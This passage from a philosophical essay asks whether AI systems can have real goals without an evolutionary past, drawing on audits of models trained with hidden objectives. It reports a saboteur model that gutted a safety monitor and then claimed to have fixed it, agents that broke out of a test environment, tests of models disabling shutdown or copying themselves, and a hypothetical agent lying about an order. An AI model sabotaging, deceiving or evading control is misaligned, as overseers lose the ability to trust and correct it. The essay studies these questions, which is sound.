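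*Instrumental succession* (2026), which also uses the different origins of humans and AI to predict how they will differ, states that the "primary terminal goal of humans is to reproduce". This confuses what natural selection favoured in people's ancestors with what people want. A nun who keeps a vow of celibacy, for example, has a goal that directly opposes reproduction. An evolutionary theorist may be able to explain why religious celibacy exists, perhaps by how the tradition spreads from mind to mind, but explaining her goal would not be a reason to deny that she has it.

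A hunger striker may have a firm sense of who she is, and her refusal to eat may be as non-negotiable as any drive, but it works against her survival. If every real goal served an impulse to survive, she would be starving herself for no purpose. In fact she has demands, which the prison can discuss with her.

The closest human parallel to a machine's goal is one that comes from a promise. Ruth promises a dying friend that she will look after his parrot, which bites, shrieks at dawn and may live another thirty years. She doesn't like birds and would never have taken this one if he hadn't asked. Her goal is narrow, and her friend gave it to her in a single conversation, much as a user gives an agent a task. She turns down holidays for years to keep her promise. Nobody would deny that caring for the parrot is really one of her goals.

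Boudry probably wouldn't say so either. His definition mentions *bundles* of drives, so he may mean that evolved creatures have fixed drives underneath their more particular goals. Ruth keeps her promise because she loved her friend and wants to be someone people can trust, and those attitudes may depend on drives that evolved in social animals. On this reading, a machine has only the narrow target and no drives underneath it.

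This version of the distinction is more believable, but it can no longer discount a goal for being narrow, dependent on context or given by someone else, because Ruth's goal is all three. The remaining difference is that the machine lacks a further motive behind its target. The same issue arose with the temporary manager and her sticky note. Whether a system has such a motive depends on how it works now. If the motive must also have evolved, it has to be enough that the underlying drives evolved, since selection never acted on Ruth's concern for this parrot.

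Even the underlying drives aren't quite as fixed as the definition suggests, because natural selection can produce creatures that don't always put their own survival first. Boudry and Friederich note that some social insects die attacking intruders and that parents risk their lives for their children. They explain these exceptions by inclusive fitness, which also counts the reproductive success of relatives.

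### Can a model deceive anyone if it has nothing to gain?

Boudry uses the distinction to argue that language models don't deceive. In biology, he says, deception is the strategic transmission of false information to benefit one's own survival or reproduction. It doesn't have to be conscious. A moth doesn't know that its wing pattern misleads birds, but the genes for the pattern spread because it misleads them. A language model has no such stake once its developer has deployed it, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Boudry concludes that it only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its undying love only appears to love.

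Suppose the shop's sales agent tells the owner that a supplier has confirmed an order, although the agent's own records show that the supplier never answered. On Boudry's account, the agent hasn't deceived her, because saying so could not help it survive or reproduce.

If an eighty-year-old man with no living relatives tells his doctor that he has given up smoking when he hasn't, he is lying, even though the future of his genes doesn't depend on whether she believes him. A woman who is hiding a stranger in her attic and tells the secret police that the house is empty is also deceiving them, even though the lie benefits only the stranger and she may die for it.

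Boudry could say that the old man's capacity for lying evolved because lying benefited his ancestors. This is probably true, but it shifts the question from what the man stands to gain now to what his ancestors gained. If past gains count for him, they have to count for the model too. During training, a false answer that convinces a human judge gets the same reward as a true one, and training strengthens the weights that produced it. Unless Boudry can give a reason for treating the two differently, it would be a double standard to count what the man's ancestors gained but only what the model stands to gain after training.

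One possible reason appears in a remark Boudry quotes from Eric Drexler, an engineer and writer on AI. Drexler observes that selection in machine learning works on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". But Boudry also says that genes are what ultimately matter in evolution, and a gene isn't a whole system either, but a pattern in DNA that outlasts the organism carrying it. Boudry would do better to stress that genes make competing copies of themselves, while training mostly adjusts a single set of weights. However, theorists who think neural connections can acquire functions by outlasting their rivals would not accept that copying is essential.

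Boudry's other writings weaken the claim that nothing is at stake. In the essay about the brooms, Boudry argues that deception reduces a model's fitness, because AI companies respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. If so, a model's propagation depends on how well it deceives, since a model that deceives undetected avoids both responses. Boudry and Friederich also accept that talk of selfish genes applies, strictly speaking, to domesticated breeds, so we could say that cocker spaniel genes manipulate people into copying them by producing irresistible puppies. They call such talk gratuitous because the breeders' tastes already explain the floppy ears, and they say the same about simple AI systems. They may be right that the feedback loop adds little to the explanation, but it still exists.

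Boudry has a better argument for doubting that models deceive. Following Séb Krier, who works on AI at Google, he says that models learn from human text to continue a story in a fitting way. If you put one in a scenario about a rogue AI, it will write what a rogue AI would say. The sales agent's false report might likewise be just what agents in such situations tend to write. We could test this without mentioning reproduction. If the agent lies only when the owner can't check, alters its records to match, and stops lying once the truth would serve it just as well, then story continuation is a poor explanation for its behavior.

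### Predicting drives and defining goals

One could defend Boudry by reading him as using selection history to predict which drives a system will have, not to define what a goal is. On this reading, his subject is selfishness, and "nothing much" means nothing like greed, ambition or a fear of death. Harold's stamps and Ruth's parrot would not count against him, because he would not be claiming that every goal is a fixed drive.

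Many of his statements fit this reading. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich conclude that if AI systems competed for survival over many generations, they might well come to resist being switched off. They also say we would have to regard AI systems with situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what they are and how they came about, as agents in a sense close to the full human one. Such an agent would be selfish to the extent that its own continued existence was among its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers wanted. Boudry and Friederich don't add that it would have to have evolved.

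The essay about the brooms is just as permissive. It says that a desire for self-preservation must be "either programmed directly" or produced by thousands of generations of blind selection. If a programmer could create the desire directly, having it can't require an evolutionary past.

Other statements are hard to read this way. One section of the July essay is headed "'Goals' are not goals", which denies that programmed goals are goals at all. Boudry also writes that AI systems don't "want" anything beyond what people have programmed into them. His quotation marks around "want" suggest that they don't really want even that, though the sentence could mean that they do. The clearest example is in the argument about deception, where he says that a model lacks even a "locus of interest", which he explains as a feedback loop of differential replication. That makes reproduction part of what it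 *is* to have an interest, so nothing about how a model works now could give it one.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, which requires only the prediction that blind selection produces dangerous drives, so he could give up these statements and lose little. But predicting an agent's drives from its history can fail if drives can also arise another way, and critics have proposed at least one. An agent may resist being switched off because it can't finish its task if it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. The joint paper sets it aside as outside its scope, and Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative.

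A model might also learn by imitation to act as if it wants to survive, because human writing is full of people who don't want to die. Boudry mentions human text to explain why a model can look malicious without being so. But if a system reliably hid copies of itself whenever someone threatened to delete it, its owner would have the same practical problem whether the system had evolved this habit or learned it from human writing.

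### Is it enough that talk of motives is useful?

Krier gives his view of AI drives in his criticism of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The scenario recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Krier objects to many of its proposals and to its picture of AI, which he calls the "Sand God" view. He questions whether AI's capabilities must come "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own", though he says his doubts are not about how capable AI will become.

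The AI Futures Project quoted this passage in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* and asked how else anyone is supposed to talk about what AI systems do. It said that researchers inside the leading companies routinely speak of a model's motivations because taking the "intentional stance" towards AI is useful and predictive. The term comes from Daniel Dennett and means explaining something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The group added that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals.

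Boudry thinks the last remark misreads Krier, and he is right. A "unitary" system is one whose goals are coherent enough for us to treat it as a single agent, and there could be thousands of those. But when Boudry quotes the group's sentence about usefulness, he stops before the words about the intentional stance. Those words matter because he and Friederich already accept that we can take this stance towards a chess program. They treat the program's goal as figurative because it is short-sighted and conditional, and because the program can't reflect on it. These reasons concern how the program works, and they would apply equally to a chess program that had evolved.

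What the usefulness of such talk proves depends partly on one's theory of desire. Interpretationists hold that wanting something, even for people, is just being open to this kind of interpretation. Others will reply that sailors can usefully call the sea angry even though it feels no anger. On either view, each attribution needs its own evidence. If we say that the sales agent is trying to reach its target, we can predict that it will look for another supplier when the first one drops out. If we say that it wants to survive, we should predict that it will resist being switched off even after it has reached the target. Success with the first prediction is no evidence of a desire to survive, which is the kind of drive that Krier doubts.

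Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that we tend to expect any new intelligence to resemble evolved ones because every intelligence we have known came from biological evolution. This is a sensible warning, and it gives us reason to distrust the assumption that a clever machine will be ambitious, but it does not justify assuming that the machine has no goals.

In another passage that Boudry quotes, Drexler points out that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of models, each of which does a brief task, with no lasting entity that unites them. If the sales agent works like this, it isn't obvious what has the goal of raising sales. The same objection would be fair against a group of people, since a committee whose members change every week may never settle on an aim. But groups with changing members can also keep an aim for a very long time, as when several generations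 of masons built a cathedral. If the models pass on their notes and each takes up the target where the last one stopped, the goal may belong to the whole arrangement, whether or not the models evolved.

### Waiting to be asked

Boudry also argues from how AI systems behave. If nobody asks them anything, he writes, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time". He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who thinks that even a superintelligent machine would wait for our input, because we would have designed it that way.

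Some AI agents are counterexamples to Boudry's general claim. The shop's owner could set up her sales agent to check the stock every morning, and it might then search the web for a cheaper supplier, send an email or place an order without anyone asking it to that day.

One could reply that a person still has to set up such an agent, and that the network inside it computes nothing until software sends it an input. The second point is true, but the software can send one whenever a timer goes off or an email arrives, so the system doesn't have to wait for a person to ask. Human brains don't run without input either, since they constantly receive signals from the body and its surroundings.

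A commenter on Boudry's essay raised a different kind of case, in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Somebody had presumably given the agents a task, so the incident doesn't show that an AI will start work unasked. It is more relevant to Boudry's claim that these systems want nothing beyond what people programmed into them. He could answer that the break-in was only a means to the task, but choosing a means nobody had foreseen is some evidence that a system is pursuing a goal.

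Even a system that always waited for a request might have goals once it started acting. Neurologists have described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, who sit for hours doing nothing and report that their minds are empty. Many of them can still do things competently when asked. When such a patient lays the table because a nurse has asked her to, she is trying to lay the table. She can still pursue a goal that someone gives her, although she has lost the ability to start on her own and perhaps most of her standing wishes. A chatbot that acts only on request could be in a similar position.

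Initiative doesn't seem to need an evolutionary past either. Engineers can make a language model act unprompted by connecting it to a timer and some tools. If acting unprompted is a sign of real wanting, a machine can show that sign without having evolved. If it isn't, a chatbot's waiting for prompts gives us little reason to think it wants nothing.

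## A hidden objective found by auditors: when history is only evidence

Boudry uses a machine's history to predict its goals. Auditors usually start from a model's behavior instead and try to infer its goals from that, sometimes without knowing how its developers trained it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep quiet about it, then challenged four teams to find out what the objective was. The model was a reward hacker: it sought high scores at the expense of doing its job properly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this out. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that the auditors had varying degrees of access. Auditors could recover the objective with software that picks out features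 inside the network, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

Sheshadri and colleagues reused several of the study's methods. They trained some of their own models on documents that describe a behaviour, rather than examples that demonstrate it, and then trained the models not to admit to it. They also borrowed an auditing technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when responding as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

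### What an audit can find without the training records

AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these look like goals, such as secretly trying to make users emotionally attached. Others are closer to habits, such as getting peppier as a conversation goes on.

The auditor was an AI system built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question the target model at length but never saw the training data. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best additional tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 per cent.

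The auditor's success at finding hidden behaviour depended heavily on the target model's training history. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing.

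Sheshadri and colleagues knew exactly what they had tried to put into each model, but they still tested it in 50 scenarios to see whether it behaved as intended. Similarly, parents who have paid for ten years of piano lessons have to hear their daughter play to find out whether she can. Records of deliberate training can also be incomplete. The original model had quirks of its own, so an auditor could have correctly reported one of them and still lost the game.

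Sometimes the auditor could recover part of the history from the model itself. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. When the auditor made it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training examples. This trace of training was a useful clue, but the auditor confirmed the favouritism by testing how the model now treated people from different companies. When it could generate user messages this way, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

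People can do well at this too, at least when a model isn't hiding much. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Bowman, who didn't know which was which, had two hours to study reports and transcripts from an automated auditor. He identified all five correctly and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent. One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor looked for, then reported that it had fixed the problem. In its summary, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because it overlooked the incriminating transcripts among thousands of others.

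Training records can provide evidence of a hidden objective when behaviour doesn't. Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who examined only a model's behaviour missed its secret loyalty unless they already knew whom it favoured, but screening the training data flagged planted examples.

At other times people notice a trait before they look for its history. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit partly to rewards it had given while training a "Nerdy" personality. This was a habit of speech and probably not a goal, but nobody needed to know its origin to be sure the models had it.

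These audits may make the task look easier than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour instilled by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether auditing tools that help with implanted behaviours will also help with naturally occurring ones. Developers still examine behaviour when they check their own models for unwanted aims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scenarios in which a model can disable its own scheduled shutdown or copy itself outside the organisation, and a second model scores what it does.

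A philosopher who thinks that history is part of what a goal is can accept all of this. Every model in these audits has a training history, so none of them can show whether a goal could exist without one. But she can't also insist that people verify a goal's history before attributing it, because Bowman used transcripts of the saboteurs' behaviour to work out correctly what they were doing.

### People who defend choices they did not make

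People's reports of their own preferences are often unreliable. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the picture they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other picture instead.

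Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13 per cent. Counting those who mentioned it in an interview afterwards, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. The switch was not significantly easier to spot when the two faces looked less alike. Participants gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected, with as much confidence, detail and emotion as when they explained their real choices. Some of the reasons could not have been true. For example, one participant who had picked a blonde woman said that he had chosen her for her dark hair.

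Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it. The researchers called the effect choice blindness, and it extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the samples. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still fail to notice such changes when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

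The participants still had preferences, since they had just pointed to the face they liked better. Those preferences may have been slight, whereas Ben would surely notice if somebody swapped his Blue Jackets jersey for a rival team's. But the experiments show that a person's account of why they prefer something can be worthless. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which people normally invent their explanations, and the claim that an explanation is truthful needs an argument.

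We accept that people have preferences without requiring a record of where those preferences came from. If a man buys grapefruit jam every week and obviously enjoys it, he likes grapefruit jam, even if his story about how he came to like it is nonsense. Likewise, if a model gives a false account of why it chose something, that is a reason to distrust its explanations, but only a weak reason to deny that it had a preference.

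### Why we might ask for more evidence from a machine

A critic can reply that the jam buyer has a brain and body much like other people's, inherited from the same ancestors. When other people buy the same jam every week, it's because they want it, so a similar desire best explains his behaviour. We have no such starting point with a machine. The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a similar point about feeling in Undark's interview *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023). He thinks we can reasonably infer feelings from the behaviour of animals that evolved as we did and have similar nervous systems, but not from the behaviour of AI that has learned to mimic humans.

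Andrews and Birch (2023), in *What has feelings?*, call this the gaming problem. Their main example is LaMDA, a Google language model that told the engineer Blake Lemoine it was deeply afraid of being turned off. From a person, this would be good evidence of fear. But LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of fear that other people found believable. Such a system can produce a convincing plea whether or not it feels anything, so the plea is no longer evidence of feeling. The same problem arises with facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when trainee doctors press too hard. Its grimace is no evidence of pain, because the robot just registers pressure and produces a typical human expression.

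Shared ancestry can't be all that matters here. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny worm-like creature that lived more than 500 million years ago, and octopus brains are organised very differently from ours. Andrews and Birch still think we can learn about an animal's pain from whether it tends its wounds or gives up something valuable to avoid injury, and an octopus hasn't learned from human writing which behaviour people find persuasive.

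In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) think that if an alien stepped out of a spaceship and greeted you, you should assume by default that it was conscious, even though it shared no ancestors with you. Otherwise, humans would be among the few sophisticated creatures in the universe that were conscious, which would be a strange piece of luck. They don't think you should make the same assumption about a robot that engineers designed to imitate people, even if its behavior is just as sophisticated.

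They explain the difference with a theory of mimicry. Birds avoid monarch butterflies, which are toxic, and viceroy butterflies have evolved to look like monarchs. In general, the original has an observable feature S1 (the monarch's wing pattern) that normally indicates a further feature F (toxicity), and the mimic has a matching observable feature S2 (the viceroy's wing pattern). A case counts as mimicry if S2 is best explained by how some audience responds to its resemblance to S1, rather than by the mimic having F. We then can't infer F from S2 without further evidence.

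A toy that says "hello" when a child turns it on fits this definition, because it gives a greeting without intending to greet anyone. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models fit it too, because pre-training rewards them only for matching human text. A model trained on different text would have given different answers, even if the world had stayed the same. Children also learn by copying, but a child who cries for food usually does so because she is hungry.

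*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects to arguments of this kind. It argues that if a machine behaves exactly like a person, treating it differently must rely on something outside the interaction, namely metaphysical commitments. This would undermine the standard we use to attribute consciousness to anyone. But facts outside an interaction can be ordinary evidence about it. If two love letters contain the same words, it is still reasonable to trust one less after learning that its sender copied it from a book of model letters.

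We follow the same rule with people. If a hostage says on video that he wants to stay with his captors, we ask whether they wrote the statement for him. Even if they did, that wouldn't show that he has no desires, or even that he wants to leave, so we look for better evidence. If he goes back to his captors of his own accord after his release, we may decide that he meant what he said.

The mimicry argument therefore supports an evidential requirement, not a constitutive one. A viceroy might turn out to be toxic to some predators, and Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that a language model might likewise succeed at mimicry by acquiring internal states like ours. They explicitly decline to endorse Millikan's and Dretske's view that Swampman's origins deprive him of a mind. Their claim is about what a system's history entitles us to believe, and they take no position on whether that history determines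 if the system is conscious. A critic who claims that a machine *can't* have goals without the right past needs a different argument.

### From feelings to goals

Andrews and Birch write about sentience, the capacity to feel, and Schwitzgebel and Pober about consciousness. Extending their arguments to goals takes some work, especially as both pairs seem to accept goals in machines fairly readily. Andrews and Birch imagine a system whose objective is to maximise user-satisfaction scores, and which learns that users are happier when they believe it is sentient. They may be using "objective" loosely, since they also say that gaming requires no intentions. But their example requires a system that can have an objective without feelings. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't insist that current AI falls short of human-level "behavioural sophistication", which includes complex goal-seeking. They define this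 sophistication by patterns of behaviour, without assuming consciousness or any particular internal design.

The mimicry argument extends to goals only if a system can show the signs of a goal without having it. It clearly can when the sign is a statement. If the shop's sales agent writes that it is desperate to reach this month's target, it may do so only because salespeople write such things.

The same is true of a confession. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs wrote in its private reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". But the researchers had trained that model partly on documents describing it as a saboteur, so it might have written the sentence even if it had no such goal. An auditor who knew about the documents should therefore give the confession less weight and rely more on what the model did to Anthropic's code.

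A system's actions are harder to explain away. An actor can show every outward sign of pain without being in pain. But suppose an actor pretending to try to escape from a locked room tries the door, then the window, and finally unscrews the hinges and leaves. He was trying to get out, and if he did it for the applause, he had that goal as well.

On a pleasure-based theory of desire, if we doubt that a machine can feel pleasure, we must also doubt that it desires anything. Goals in the thinner sense don't require consciousness, so that doubt doesn't extend to them. With these goals, mimicry mostly leaves us unsure *which* one a system has. The sales agent may be working to raise sales, or only to please its owner, and for months the two could lead to the same behaviour. The teams in Marks's contest faced this kind of problem, since a reward hacker can look like a system that is trying to do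 its job. An auditor who knows what earned a reward in training has a better idea of which alternatives to test. For instance, she might give the sales agent a chance to make the figures look better without selling anything.

### Behaviour that no text describes

The gaming problem is most serious when a behaviour resembles something people have often written about, as LaMDA's plea did. It is less serious when a system flexibly pursues an outcome over a long time in circumstances that no text describes.

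Suppose the sales agent works for three months in a shop that sells only left-handed tools. The shop's main supplier has an ordering system with a fault that nobody has seen before, and a new local rule forbids deliveries on most days. The agent tries one way of ordering and abandons it when parcels go missing. It finds a second way, notices that sales are still falling because customers dislike the new packaging, and changes the packaging. No text contains this sequence of steps for the agent to copy.

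A critic could say the agent is copying how determined managers behave in general. That may be true, but to do so under these conditions, it has to work out which actions will raise sales in this shop and keep choosing them as conditions change. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that if a mimicry task is demanding enough, the obvious way to keep acting as if you had a long-term memory is to have one. Similarly, the obvious way to keep acting as if you were pursuing a sales target, whatever goes wrong, is to pursue it. By contrast, Butlin's supervised copy of a game player has learned only to match another player's moves, so it might well fail if the game's layout changed.

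Some impressive performances fail this test. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that a mimic only needs to be good enough for its audience, and people are often easy to impress. Even a polished ten-minute demonstration of a familiar task is weak evidence of a goal. A better test would give the agent obstacles its developers hadn't foreseen and check whether it gave up on methods that no longer worked.

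### When the records favour the machine

Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that later training can make a language model less of a mimic by rewarding correct answers and successful actions. They think models' core abilities still rely on mimicry from pre-training. But if developers someday train models mainly by rewarding them for achieving practical goals in the world, the mimicry argument will no longer apply. How close a particular model has come to this depends on its training, so a critic who relies on mimicry has to check the training records, which may count against him. If they show that developers rewarded a sales agent for thousands of real sales and penalised it for merely sounding like a salesman, imitation becomes a worse explanation of what it does.

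A model's training data can also be useful evidence. Andrews and Birch imagine a chatbot that refuses to write an advertisement for a soldering iron because it would rather convince the user that it is sentient. They point out that their own essay will soon be in some models' training data, so a model that repeated the chatbot's speech would prove nothing. By the same reasoning, a thorough search that found nothing like an agent's behaviour in its training data would weaken the suspicion that it was copying. Researchers could also train two versions of a model, one without any stories about machines that resist being switched off, and see whether both resisted.

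Nobody could do this with a person. Ben's childhood left no such record, and nobody could raise him a second time without hockey. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that asking Ben might not help much either. A machine's defender may therefore be able to offer better evidence about the machine's history than any human can offer about their own.

In practice, the evidence may be hard to use. A search for exact phrases will miss paraphrases, and the training data may be too large for anyone to read. Even people with full access can overlook important evidence, as OpenAI overlooked the rewards that led to the goblins. If a developer keeps its data secret, outsiders may have no access. A critic can then fairly say that nobody has ruled out mimicry. But an auditor can still put an obstacle in the system's way and see what it does.
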